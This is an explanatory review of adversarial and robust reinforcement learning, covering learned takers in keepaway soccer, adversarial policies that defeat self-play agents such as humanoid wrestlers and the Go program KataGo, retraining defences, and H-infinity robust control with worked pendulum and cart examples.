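The takers in these experiments follow a short script. The two best placed to reach the ball run toward it, and any others block passing lanes. In the three-against-two game, both takers therefore always chase the ball and neither marks a receiver.

Stone and Sutton first tried to train takers in 2001. Their learned takers beat a random policy and a policy in which every taker chases the ball, and the best of them roughly matched the scripted policy. The scripted and all-chase policies are identical with two takers, so the comparison must have used at least three. Stone and Sutton give no episode lengths. They suggest that their state description, which they designed for keepers, may not have suited takers.

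In *A New Perspective to the Keepaway Soccer*, Iscen and Erogul (2008) designed the learning problem around the takers. Each taker could go to the ball or mark a particular keeper. A keeper makes decisions only while it has the ball, but a taker has to act all the time, and if it switches actions every tenth of a second, it may never reach a keeper. Iscen and Erogul therefore made takers repeat each chosen action for 15 time steps, about as long as a successful pass takes. This made early learning easier but slowed the takers' reactions.

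They tried two descriptions of the state. One lists the distance from every taker to every keeper, which makes six variables in the three-against-two game. The other lists a taker's own distance to each keeper and, for each fellow taker, only which keeper is nearest, which makes four. The difference grows with team size, and with four keepers and three takers the descriptions have 12 and 6 variables. The takers learned using Sarsa(λ) with tile coding. Their reward was 1 at the end of an episode and 0 before then, with a discount factor of 0.8, so ending the episode sooner gave a higher return.

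Scripted takers needed 29.2 seconds on average to end an episode against hand-coded keepers. Learned takers needed 16.3 seconds with the full list of distances and 12.9 with the compact description. The figures for learned takers appear to include the training period, so they probably understate how good the takers became.

Iscen and Erogul then used keepers that other researchers had trained earlier, with some of the longest possession times among learned keepers. The scripted takers were the only earlier takers Iscen and Erogul had for comparison, so those keepers had presumably trained against them. They held the ball for 26.7 seconds against the script. Against learned takers, their possession time fell by between 40% and 62%, depending on how the takers had trained:

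| Takers' training opponents | All distances | Compact description |
|---|---|---|
| The same trained keepers | 10.9 s | 11.1 s |
| Hand-coded keepers | 10.1 s | 11.1 s |
| Keepers that were also learning | 15.1 s | 15.9 s |

Takers that had practised only against hand-coded keepers did about as well as takers trained against the keepers used in the test. Iscen and Erogul infer that the two kinds of keeper play alike. The takers may instead have learned a tactic that is useful against almost any keepers, such as covering a receiver while a teammate approaches the ball. Either way, the keepers' long possession times had depended heavily on takers leaving the receivers unmarked.

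The takers in the last row of the table trained against keepers that were learning at the same time. They beat the script comfortably but were clearly worse than the others. Iscen and Erogul think these takers did worse because they had practised against keepers that were also just starting to learn. Iscen and Erogul tested only the takers from those sessions, so the result does not show whether joint training produces better keepers. It also does not show how well the takers would have done if both sides had trained for longer.

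*MARLeME* (Kazhdan, Shams and Liò, 2020) examines what takers learn in *takeaway*, the version of the game in which takers learn against hand-coded keepers. Three takers played against four keepers, and the researchers fitted a ranking of simple rules to the takers' recorded decisions. For all three takers, the top rule was to tackle the ball-holder when closest to it. The next four rules for the second taker all concerned marking the third keeper, and those for the third taker all concerned marking the fourth keeper. The takers seem to have divided up the marking, although the researchers supplied the rules and the fitting only ranked them.

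### What possession time leaves untested

Marking receivers is a fair tactic that a competent human opponent would use, so keepers that cannot cope with a taker that learns it have a weakness that matters in the game itself. But most of the research used a single scripted opponent, so the keepers did not need to learn to handle marking.

There is good evidence that keepers adapt closely to their training conditions. Stone and Sutton trained keepers on a 25-metre field, where they held the ball for 15.0 seconds. On a 15-metre field, the same keepers held it for 6.3 seconds, compared with 11.0 seconds for keepers trained on that field. Kalyanakrishnan and Stone found a similar effect with teammates. When playing with hand-coded teammates, passing policies held the ball for 15.3 seconds if they had trained with those teammates and 11.7 seconds if they had trained with randomly moving ones. Neither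 experiment changed the takers, but a policy that depends so much on the field and its teammates probably depends on the takers too.

A long possession time against the script therefore doesn't establish low exploitability. Measuring exploitability requires the value of the game and the keepers' result against a best response, and both are unknown. Unlike Littman's grid soccer, keepaway is asymmetric. The keepers have an extra player and start with the ball, so no break-even score marks equilibrium play. The trained keepers that fell from 26.7 seconds to 10.1 would have almost no exploitability if the best possible keepers could guarantee only 10 seconds, but they would be highly exploitable if the best could guarantee 20.

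In Iscen and Erogul's experiments, hand-coded keepers lasted 12.9 seconds against the better of the takers trained to beat them, and the previously trained keepers lasted 10.9. If the takers were close to best responses in both cases, the trained keepers fall at least two seconds short of what some keepers can guarantee against any takers. That is a big assumption, since the takers may have learned better against one team than the other, and Iscen and Erogul do not report how much their results vary between training runs.

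A more direct test would be to freeze the keepers, train takers against them as Littman trained his challengers, and then see whether new keepers did better against takers trained in the same way. Stone and Sutton proposed a related experiment in 2001, in which keepers and takers would take turns training against each other, and Stone and colleagues still listed it as future work in 2005. Alternating training could cycle, with each side forgetting how to handle the other's earlier tactics. To detect this, researchers would have to keep old opponents and test against them as well as the latest ones.

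Even a well-trained taker may fail to exploit some of the keepers' weaknesses because its designers limited its actions. Iscen and Erogul's takers could only chase the ball or mark a keeper, and had to stick with each choice for a second and a half. The simulator allows much finer control, and a taker that could fake a run or step into a passing lane at the last moment might well end episodes sooner.

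## Opponents trained to beat one fixed agent

Training takers against keepers that have stopped learning would show how badly a keepaway team can lose to an opponent that has practised against it. Gleave and colleagues ran this kind of test on simulated robots, and several of them later ran it with other researchers on KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. The agents they tested had learned by *self-play* rather than against a scripted opponent. In self-play, an agent practises against current or older copies of itself or, if the two sides have different jobs, against an opponent that learns alongside it. Designers don't have to write an opponent, and the opposition gets stronger as the agent does.

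### Why self-play can leave weaknesses

A policy's results against copies of itself are weak evidence of how exploitable it is. In a symmetric game, any policy ties on average with an exact copy of itself. In rock-paper-scissors, "always rock" draws every round against itself, but its exploitability is 1 because "always paper" beats it every round. A policy that beats its older versions has improved in some way, but it may still lose to a different kind of opponent.

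Copies also tend to share habits. If neither player ever tries a tactic, neither learns to answer it. In theory, self-play can overcome this, because idealized forms of it provably converge to an equilibrium, as Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) note in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. In practice, training uses a neural network and a limited number of games, so it may settle on a policy that plays well only against opponents like itself.

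Designers who rely on self-play often assume that the game is *transitive*, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A also beats C. Rock-paper-scissors is not transitive. The experiments on humanoids and on KataGo both found cycles, even though sumo and Go appear transitive because professionals reliably beat amateurs.

### Turning the victim into part of the environment

When the victim's policy is fixed, its choices are just another source of chance. Let π(b | s) be the probability that the victim takes action b in state s. Let P(s′ | s, a, b) be the probability that the game then moves to state s′ if the adversary takes action a. The adversary faces a Markov decision process with the transition probabilities

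P′(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π(b | s) P(s′ | s, a, b).

Suppose a penalty kicker shoots left 70% of the time, and a goalkeeper saves 80% of shots on the side it dives to and 10% of the others. Diving left saves 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 59% of shots, and diving right saves 31%. The goalkeeper can learn these figures without knowing the kicker's policy, by trying both dives and seeing how often each one works.

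The reduction is less simple when the victim has a memory. Such a victim may act differently in the same position depending on what came before, so the state has to include its memory, which the adversary cannot observe. Ten of the eleven victims that Gleave and colleagues attacked had networks with memory, and adversaries trained with PPO still beat several of them.

Gleave and colleagues argue that a frozen victim is realistic because engineers usually validate a safety-critical system and then freeze it, so that further learning cannot introduce new faults.

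### A blocker that never stands up

Trapit Bansal and colleagues had trained the victims by self-play against randomly chosen older versions of their opponents. In *You Shall Not Pass*, a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. *Kick and Defend* is a penalty shoot-out. In *Sumo Humans*, two humanoids each try to stay standing until the other falls, and *Sumo Ants* is the same contest between four-legged robots.

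Gleave and colleagues trained each adversary for 20 million time steps, less than 3% of the 680 million to 1,360 million that the victims had trained for. Training each one took about eight hours on four processor cores. The adversary received a reward only at the end of a game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or draw. The researchers trained five adversaries against each victim, each from a different random seed, and reported the results of the best one over 1,000 games.

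In *You Shall Not Pass*, the normal blocker won 47% of games and the adversary won 86%. The adversary fell to the ground in a contorted position and never stood up or tried to block the runner. The runner usually fell over without being touched. The adversarial goalkeeper in *Kick and Defend* never stood up either.

An adversary that falls in *Sumo Humans* loses at once, so it learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over while trying to tackle it in 88% of games. Against the other two victims, the adversaries won 62% and 45% of games, less than normal opponents did. The adversaries did much worse in *Sumo Ants*. Gleave and colleagues suggest that a victim is easier to attack when the adversary controls more of what it observes. A humanoid wrestler observes 24 numbers describing the positions of its opponent's joints, while an ant observes only 15. The hypothesis is plausible,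 but the evidence for it is weak because it compares only two body shapes, which also differ in balance and movement.

To find out why lying down worked, Gleave and colleagues "masked" the runner by replacing its observation of the blocker's position with a fixed, typical starting position. They left the blockers unchanged.

| Blocker | Wins against normal runner | Wins against masked runner |
|---|---|---|
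| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% |

Masking the runner's view of the blocker hurts the runner against a normal blocker but makes it almost unbeatable against the adversary. The adversary therefore wins through what the runner observes, not by getting in its way. Extra information never reduces an ideal reasoner's expected performance, because it can ignore whatever is useless, but the runner's network could not ignore the blocker's posture.

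The results also form a cycle. The adversary beats the normal runner, the masked runner beats the adversary, and the normal runner does better than the masked one against a normal blocker.

### Rewarding the adversary for the victim's losses

Many games are not exactly zero-sum, because a draw may penalize both players or the designers may reward useful intermediate steps. In the video game StarCraft II, for example, an agent may earn rewards for collecting resources, which an adversary can do without harming its victim.

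Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games*, trained the adversary to maximize its own return minus the victim's. Their algorithm uses a separate network to predict each return and makes PPO-style updates based on the difference. The attacker has to know the victim's rewards during training, but not its observations or network weights. In an exactly zero-sum game, the difference is twice the adversary's return, so Guo and colleagues expect their method to have no advantage there.

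The change made the most difference in StarCraft II, where the new adversary won 98% of games, compared with 31% for one trained by the earlier method. In *Sumo Ants*, the new adversary learned to jump out of the ring, and it avoided defeat in about 88% of games. This exploited a flaw in the rules. Guo and colleagues scored a fall as a draw if the player hadn't touched its opponent, while Gleave and colleagues had scored it as a loss. Blinding the victim to the adversary made almost no difference to the results.

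In StarCraft II, a blinded victim, which could not observe its adversary, avoided defeat in 98% of games against the earlier kind of adversary, so it could still play. Against the new adversary, it avoided defeat in only 24% of games. Confusing observations cannot explain the new adversary's wins in those games, because the victim could not observe it.

### KataGo and the ring of stones

The humanoid victims were not especially skilled, and a more capable agent might not have had the same weakness. Wang and colleagues chose a harder target, the Go program KataGo. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 board. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it, and the player who controls more of the board wins.

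KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning from a position. A tree search uses the network to examine possible continuations, and the number of *visits* measures how much the program searches before each move. With no search, KataGo is about as strong as a top professional, and with 4,096 visits it is much stronger than the best human players.

Wang and colleagues trained adversaries on games against frozen copies of KataGo. When searching ahead, an adversary used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, because its own network would have predicted what the adversary itself would play. The attacker must therefore be able to run KataGo's network on any position, but doesn't need to read its weights. Training began against weak early versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as the adversary started winning.

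The first adversary was trained with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It claimed one corner and left a few stones scattered through KataGo's much larger territory. KataGo then passed, and the adversary ended the game by passing too. Under the scoring rules used in KataGo's training, the stray stones cancelled KataGo's territory, so the adversary won. Wang and colleagues patched this by forbidding KataGo to pass while a further move could still affect the result. The adversary then lost all 1,000 games against the patched version.

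The researchers repeated the attack on the patched program and got an adversary that used a different method, which they show on their website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. The adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones around one of its own groups, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo has many chances to save its stones but doesn't take them. It typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before.

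This "cyclic" adversary took 14% as much computing to train as KataGo. It also beat KataGo without the patch, as these results show:

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's wins | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The last two figures could be off by ten points or more in either direction, but more search clearly helps KataGo. That much search is not a practical defence, because 10 million visits take over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware.

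Exploitability is easier to estimate in Go than in keepaway because the value of the game is known. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, the value is 0 when two players take each colour equally often. KataGo at 4,096 visits loses 97.3% of its games against the cyclic adversary, for an average score of about −0.95, so its exploitability is at least about 0.95 out of a possible 1. The adversary itself plays Go badly and loses to human amateurs.

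Other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Humans had far more success transferring the attack. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without computer help. He even won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose. Other players used the method to beat several more programs.

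### Retraining the victim

Gleave and colleagues tested the obvious defence, training the victim against its attacker, on the runner in *You Shall Not Pass*. The adversary's win rate fell from 87% to about 10%. When the runner trained only against the adversary, it lost its ability to play against a normal blocker. Training against both opponents preserved most of that ability, though the normal blocker's win rate rose from 48% to 57%.

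Gleave and colleagues then trained new adversaries against the repaired runners, and these won at least as often as the original adversary. Like the original, they lay on the ground, but they tripped the runner instead of confusing it from a distance. The researchers found this somewhat encouraging, because the repair had at least forced the adversary to make contact.

Guo and colleagues found the same difference between familiar and unfamiliar adversaries in StarCraft II. A victim retrained against the earlier kind of adversary avoided defeat in 87% of games against it, but in only 4% against a stronger adversary that also minimized the victim's return. A victim retrained against the stronger adversary avoided defeat in 89% of games against it and 99% against the weaker one. Training against the stronger adversary gave better protection, but neither adversary had adapted to the retrained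 victims.

KataGo's developer, David Wu, started adding positions from the cyclic attack to the program's training in December 2022. About one self-play game in 1,200 began from such a position. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then continued training the adversary against the improved networks, and it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, using a slight variation on the same attack.

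Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later KataGo networks and tested two further defences. The first was nine rounds of alternating training. In each round, an adversary learned to beat the current victim, and the victim then learned to beat that adversary. The victim played 18% of its games against the adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its ordinary skill. The second defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds its view of the board from small neighbouring patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

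The new adversaries had these results:

| Defended program | Method of attack | Adversary's wins | Program's visits per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" of two stones | 91% | 512 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 56% | 65,536 |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring around a small group | 42% | 65,536 |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Long ring | 81% | 512 |
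| KataGo after nine rounds | Long ring | 4% | 4,096 |
| Vision transformer | Ring around small groups | 78% | 65,536 |

The win rates show that every defended program could still lose to an opponent trained with relatively little computing. They can't be used to rank the defences, because the programs searched by different amounts and the adversaries trained for different lengths of time. In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, expecting to capture one back, but a rule against repeating positions forbids the recapture. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network receives an input marking the moves that this rule forbids. The adversary needed only 6% as much computing as KataGo had used.

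In alternating training, the victim from each round beat the adversary it had trained against and all earlier ones, as long as it searched a little. The two sides therefore didn't cycle, forgetting old tactics as they learned new ones. But the last adversary, trained against the final victim, still won 42% of games when that victim searched with 65,536 visits.

Another adversary, which had not trained against any of the intermediate victims, produced the two "long ring" results in the table. It started from an early version of Wang and colleagues' adversary and used less than 5% as much computing as the victim. It succeeded at 512 visits but failed at 4,096, which suggests that alternating training made KataGo harder to exploit when it searched deeply. KataGo remained easy to exploit with little search, and the adversary won more than 60% of games at 256 visits after 500 days of computing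 on a single graphics processor. That was less computing than the original adversary had needed to learn to exploit undefended KataGo.

Beating an attacker from the training set is therefore weak evidence that the victim will beat a new one. Tseng and colleagues judge robustness by how much computing a new attacker needs, whether extra search protects the victim, and whether the victim makes blunders that a human would avoid. Some defences helped by the first two measures, but none was robust by the third, because a ring of stones that looks much the same to a human can be a new problem for the program.

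### Unfamiliar positions or a gap in strategy

The adversary may win these games by leading the victim into situations far from its training data, where its network gives unreliable outputs. The masking experiment supports this explanation for the humanoids, as do measurements of activity inside their networks. Gleave and colleagues fitted a statistical model to a victim's network activity in games against a normal opponent. Under that model, activity was least probable in games against the adversary.

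Unfamiliarity alone does not explain the losses. Opponents that moved at random made the victim's network activity almost as improbable as the adversary did, but they won less than 1% of games in *You Shall Not Pass* and the sumo contests, and motionless opponents did no better. Both kinds won between 30% and 50% of games in *Kick and Defend*, so some of the adversary's success there may not have required a special posture. In the other games, the adversary had to learn particular unfamiliar postures that made the victim fail.

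In the online discussion *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, KataGo's developer offered a possible explanation for why some unfamiliar positions are so damaging. The network may judge whether a group is safe by passing simple counts of nearby empty points from stone to stone. He estimated that such a rule would work in more than 99.9% of cases, so training would do little to produce a more complicated rule that also handles rings. He was more than 70% confident that convolutional networks and scarce data were the main causes.

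Tseng and colleagues' transformer counts against the idea that convolutional networks cause the weakness. It learned only from its own games and reached roughly the level of top human players at 32,768 visits, yet it lost to ring attacks. Even the original adversary, trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. Network design may still matter, because Tseng and colleagues report that *ResTNet* (2024), which combines convolutional and transformer layers, handled a set of ring positions better than a similar-sized convolutional network, though it was still vulnerable.

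Scarce data is still a good explanation for the original weakness, but adding ring positions to the training data didn't remove it. KataGo's predictions improved sharply within two months, and the program learned to beat the original adversary. New adversaries then won with rings of a different size or with different stones inside. The network seems to have learned the particular rings in its training data but not the general idea that a person picks up from a few games.

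The other explanation is that the victims lack part of the game's strategy, which they would learn with more self-play. Some of the attacks do look strategic. The adversaries that trip the runner exploit a physical weakness, and the StarCraft II adversary beats even a blinded victim. KataGo also clearly lacks a way to defend a ring, which is a piece of Go strategy.

More self-play is much less likely to fill such a gap. KataGo had already trained for the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on a single graphics processor without learning to handle rings. If both copies in a self-play game misjudge rings, neither will try to build an attack around one, so the mistake rarely causes a loss in training. KataGo improved when Wu changed the starting positions in a tiny share of the games, which suggests that self-play can help if it starts from the right positions, though it had not found them on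 its own.

The two explanations are therefore compatible. Self-play determines which positions are rare in training, and how badly the network plays them depends on how poorly it generalizes. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the common cause in the Go programs, but allow that the problem could lie with deep learning in general. The transformer result doesn't settle this, because the transformer also learned by self-play. A better test would be a Go program of similar strength trained by a method that keeps a varied population of policies and repeatedly adds responses to them.

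A commenter on *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' summary of the defence experiments, suggested that the attacks may also work by delaying the collapse until it lies too many moves ahead for the network to detect. This fits the results of the long-ring adversary, which almost stopped winning when KataGo searched more, but fits less well with those of the adversary that still won 56% of games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits.

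Tseng and colleagues still think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust. The obstacle is the computing needed to find those attacks, since the adversaries in their alternating training used 18 times as much as the victims' defence. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a search method called MADRID that needs less computing because it looks directly for varied situations in which a fixed agent fails, without training an opponent. If it worked on Go, designers could expose a program to many more of its weaknesses before release, though this would not by itself show that none remained. The newest KataGo network in Tseng and colleagues' tests dates from May 2024, so their results don't show how a current one would fare against a newly trained adversary.

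## Treating disturbance and model error as an opponent

The adversaries in sumo and Go were players trying to win. A robot learning to walk has no such opponent, but its legs may be heavier than its designers assumed, or the floor more slippery. Control engineers often plan for these problems as if an opponent caused them, which makes the controller the protagonist in a zero-sum game.

### The worst ratio of error to disturbance

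A designer who expects random gusts can choose the controller that does best on average. *H-infinity control*, which engineers developed in the 1980s and 1990s, considers instead the disturbance that does the most harm for its size. Let w be the disturbance at each moment, and let z be the error, meaning everything that should stay small, such as the distance from a target and the effort of the motors. The system starts at its target, so all the error comes from the disturbance. The designer looks for a controller that satisfies

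Σ z² ≤ γ² Σ w²

whatever the disturbance does. The number γ is a ceiling on the ratio of error to disturbance. (It has nothing to do with the discount factor, although both fields use the same letter.)

Moving all the terms to one side turns the requirement into a game. The controller tries to keep the sum of z² − γ²w² low, and an adversary chooses w to make it high. The adversary can make w as large as it likes, but each choice subtracts γ²w² from the sum. This penalty serves as a perturbation budget without capping any single w.

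The same game covers mistakes in the model. Morimoto and Doya explain in *Robust Reinforcement Learning* that a wrong model makes the real state drift away from the predicted one, just as an outside push would. Because this drift depends on what the system is doing, a controller designed for random noise may not cope with it. H-infinity control relies on the *small-gain theorem* to handle it. Suppose the error is never more than γ times the disturbance, and the model's mistakes feed less than 1/γ times the error back as new disturbance. Each trip round this loop multiplies the signal by less than γ × 1/γ = 1, so the signal dies out and the system remains stable.

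### A game small enough to solve by hand

Suppose a cart has drifted a distance x from a line. At each step the controller moves it by u and the adversary moves it by w, so the next distance is x′ = x + u + w. The controller acts to minimize the total of x² + u² − γ²w² over all steps, and the adversary acts to maximize it.

If the cart starts twice as far away, both players' best moves double and every term in the total quadruples. The value of the game therefore has the form Px² for some number P. At each step, the players choose u and w in the expression

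x² + u² − γ²w² + P(x + u + w)².

Neither player can gain from a small change when u = −Px′ and w = Px′/γ². Substituting these into x′ = x + u + w gives x′ = x / (1 + P(1 − 1/γ²)), and the expression equals Px² only if

P = 1 + P / (1 + P(1 − 1/γ²)).

The controller then plays u = −(P − 1)x. The factor P − 1 is its *gain*, the share of the drift it corrects in one step. The adversary plays w = (P − 1)x/γ², which pushes the cart further from the line.

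This is an equilibrium with a finite value only if γ² is greater than P. A push of size w incurs a penalty of γ²w² for the adversary and adds at least about Pw² to the later total when w is large, so if P exceeds γ², the adversary's net gain grows without limit as w increases.

| Price γ² | P | Controller's gain | Adversary's push | Total if no adversary appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 1.618 | 0.618 | 0 | 1.618x² |
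| 4 | 1.758 | 0.758 | 0.190x | 1.673x² |
| 3 | 1.823 | 0.823 | 0.274x | 1.731x² |
| Approaching 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.5x | 2x² |

As the penalty on the adversary's pushes falls, the controller corrects harder, because the adversary can add to any distance left uncorrected. The last column shows how much worse each controller performs than the ordinary one when no adversary appears. The difference is only 3% for a controller designed for γ² = 4, but it reaches 24% at the limit.

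With a gain of 1, the controller cancels the whole drift at every step. Each push adds w² to the total for the distance and another w² for the correction, or 2w² in all. If γ² is below 2, each push adds more than the γ²w² subtracted for it, so the adversary can raise the total without limit. The same is true for every other controller, so the worst case no longer gives any reason to prefer one policy to another. When γ² is exactly 2, P is also 2, and the condition γ² > P already fails.

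In the cart example, the caution also protects against one kind of model error. Suppose the drift really grows by a fraction d at each step, so that x′ = (1 + d)x + u. The error then acts like a push of dx, and a controller with gain k brings the cart back to the line if d lies between k − 2 and k. The upper limit on d is 0.618 for the ordinary controller, 0.758 for the one designed for γ² = 4, and 1 for the most cautious. The lower limit also rises, from −1.382 to −1.242 and then −1. A higher gain therefore protects more against drift that grows faster than expected, but less against the opposite error, where a strong correction overshoots.

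With γ = 2, the small-gain theorem guarantees stability only for d between −0.5 and 0.5, because it must also cover errors that depend on u or on earlier positions.

### A wrong mass as an extra torque

Morimoto and Doya's main test was a pendulum that a motor must swing up and balance upright. The controller learned on a simulated pendulum one metre long, with a mass of 1 kg and a friction coefficient of 0.01. In this model, the angle θ from upright accelerates at the rate

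θ″ = g sin θ − 0.01θ′ + T,

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, θ′ is the speed of rotation and T is the motor's torque. They then tested the controller on a pendulum with a mass of 3 kg and a friction coefficient of 0.3. Gravity accelerates light and heavy pendulums equally, but the motor has only a third of its former effect:

θ″ = g sin θ − 0.1θ′ + T/3.

The two equations agree if an adversary adds the torque

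w = −(2/3)T − 0.09θ′

to the first. The heavy pendulum therefore behaves exactly like the light one with an adversary that cancels two thirds of the motor's torque and adds a little drag. If a controller can handle every torque of that size, it can handle the heavier pendulum, even though it has never trained on one.

The rewriting is exact, but it is useful only if the adversary can supply the required torque. For example, if its torque is limited to a tenth of the motor's maximum, it can imitate a pendulum of at most 1.11 kg when the motor runs at full power. Training against such an adversary gives no assurance that the policy will work on a 3 kg pendulum.

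Sometimes a bigger budget doesn't help because the adversary pushes in the wrong place. In one of Pinto and colleagues' simulations, the adversary can push only on the foot of a one-legged hopping robot. If the robot's torso is heavier than the model assumes, the missing force acts on the torso, and a push on the foot cannot in general reproduce its effects. Control theory has a related term, *mismatched uncertainty*, for errors that enter a system where the controller's own input does not. An adversary that acts only through the motors cannot reproduce those errors. *Data-Driven Robust Control of Discrete-Time Uncertain Linear Systems via Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2019) shows that a controller found by solving a Riccati equation, the general form of the equation for P above, can still stabilize a linear system with bounded errors of this kind.

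An adversary can also push in ways that no error in mass or friction would reproduce. It may slow the pendulum in one position and speed it up in another, whereas extra friction always opposes the motion. A controller designed to handle every push the adversary is allowed to make may therefore be more cautious than the likely errors justify.

### The actor, the disturber and the critic

For linear systems such as the cart, engineers can calculate the H-infinity controller directly. A pendulum that swings through a full circle is not linear, and no general formula gives its controller. When Morimoto and Doya presented their method in 2000, engineers could compute approximate solutions in advance from a model of the system. Morimoto and Doya wanted a learner to find the solution by trial and error.

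Their method adds a term to the ordinary reward r:

q = r(x, u) + γ²w²

The added term, γ²w², increases the controller's reward when the disturber pushes. The disturber tries to lower the total reward, so it gains from a push only if the push reduces the other rewards by more than γ²w². The cart game has the same term with the opposite sign, because the controller there minimizes cost instead of maximizing reward.

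Three parts learn. The *critic* estimates the discounted future total of q from each state. The *actor* chooses the motor's torque and the *disturber* chooses the push, and each adds random noise to its choice in order to explore. After each moment, the algorithm calculates an error δ, which is positive if the outcome was better than the critic's estimate. It uses δ to correct the critic and to adjust the other two parts:

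- change in actor ∝ δ × (noise in the torque),
- change in disturber ∝ −δ × (noise in the push).

For example, if the noise adds 0.2 to the torque and δ is positive, the actor will use more torque in similar states. If the noise also adds 0.2 to the push, the disturber will push less in that direction. But both pieces of noise affect the same δ, so we can't tell from δ which one helped. To avoid this problem, Morimoto trained the actor and the disturber in turns on the full pendulum.

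A second version of the method applies when the learner knows, or can learn, how a torque changes the state. It calculates the actor's and the disturber's moves from the slope of the critic's value estimate. The actor pushes the state toward higher values, and the disturber pushes it toward lower values with a force proportional to 1/γ².

Morimoto and Doya first tried a pendulum that stays close to upright, where the equations are nearly linear and the correct solution is known. With γ = 2, the critic's estimates converged to the solution of the Riccati equation within 300 trials, and the actor and disturber came close to their correct values. This is a good check of the algorithm, but learning started from a controller that already kept the pendulum stable. It doesn't show whether learning converges in such linear-quadratic games without a stable starting controller.

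They used the slope-based version for the full swing-up, with γ = 0.22. Both the robust controller and an ordinary one learned to swing up the 1 kg pendulum, and the ordinary one needed fewer swings. On the 3 kg pendulum with higher friction, the robust controller succeeded and the ordinary one failed.

In his doctoral thesis, *Hierarchical Decomposition and Min-max Strategy for Fast and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Morimoto varied how heavily the opponent was penalized for pushing. He trained each controller with a 1 kg pendulum, then found the heaviest pendulum that controller could swing up and balance.

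| γ | Heaviest pendulum |
|---|---|
| 0.40 | 2.50 kg |
| 0.45 | 2.18 kg |
| 0.50 | 2.00 kg |
| 0.55 | 1.88 kg |
| 0.60 | 1.76 kg |
| Ordinary learning | 1.70 kg |

H-infinity theory predicts this steady rise as γ falls. The gain depends heavily on the choice of γ, since at 0.60 the adversary adds only 60 grams to what the ordinary controller could already lift. Morimoto and Doya note that below some value of γ the equations have no solution, as with the cart, so γ can be reduced only so far.

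The version with a separate actor and disturber coped with a smaller change. It swung up a 1.3 kg pendulum with a friction coefficient of 0.2, while a controller trained without a disturber failed. Morimoto observed that the disturber's push, plotted over all states, had almost the opposite shape to the actor's torque. Such a push roughly imitates a heavier pendulum, which probably explains why the training transferred so well. All the tests in both works made the pendulum heavier or raised the friction, so they don't show how the robust controllers would handle a lighter pendulum, where the same torque has more effect than expected.

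Results were weaker on a harder task, in which Morimoto trained a simulated robot with three links and two joints to stand up from lying down. The actor could use up to 24 newton-metres of torque and the disturber up to 10. He then raised the friction in the hip joint to six times its training value.

| Training | Successes in 100 tries, original friction | Successes in 100 tries, higher friction |
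|---|---|---|
| Without disturber | 27 | 11 |
| With disturber | 17 | 17 |

Morimoto concludes that training with the disturber makes performance more stable but lowers it in the familiar environment. The claim about stability is plausible, since at higher friction the ordinary robot lost more than half its successes and the robust one lost none. But the robust robot succeeded only six more times in a hundred at that friction, a difference that chance could easily produce.

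This loss of nominal performance is still a concern in recent work. *LiRA* (2024) replaces full robustness with "light robustness". The designer specifies how far disturbances may reduce performance below the ideal, and the algorithm adjusts the adversary's strength during training to stay within that limit. A designer may find it easier to choose an acceptable loss than a value of γ, which has no obvious everyday meaning. *Robust Deterministic Policy Gradient for Disturbance Attenuation* (2025) brings the older control problem to deep reinforcement learning and applies it to a quadrotor, a drone with four propellers. Its motivation is that standard algorithms such as PPO may perform poorly when the pattern of disturbances changes after training.

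### An adversary that chooses the transition probabilities

Some model errors are hard to describe as forces. For example, a designer may estimate from a few trials how often a robot slips without knowing why. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, point out that such estimates are often far from accurate and that the best policy can be very sensitive to them.

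A *robust Markov decision process* replaces each estimate with a set of possibilities. For every state s and action a, the designer specifies a set U(s, a) of probability distributions over the next state. The adversary, which Nilim and El Ghaoui call "nature", picks the distribution in the set that is worst for the agent. Writing β for the discount factor, the value of a state is

V(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + β · min over p in U(s, a) of Σ p(s′)V(s′) ].

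If every set contains just one distribution, this is an ordinary Markov decision process.

Suppose a robot can take a long stride or a short step. The stride leads to a state worth 10 if it succeeds and to a fall worth 0 if it fails. The short step always leads to a state worth 5. If the stride has succeeded in 7 of 10 trials, an ordinary calculation that ignores immediate rewards and discounting gives it a value of 7, so the robot would choose the stride.

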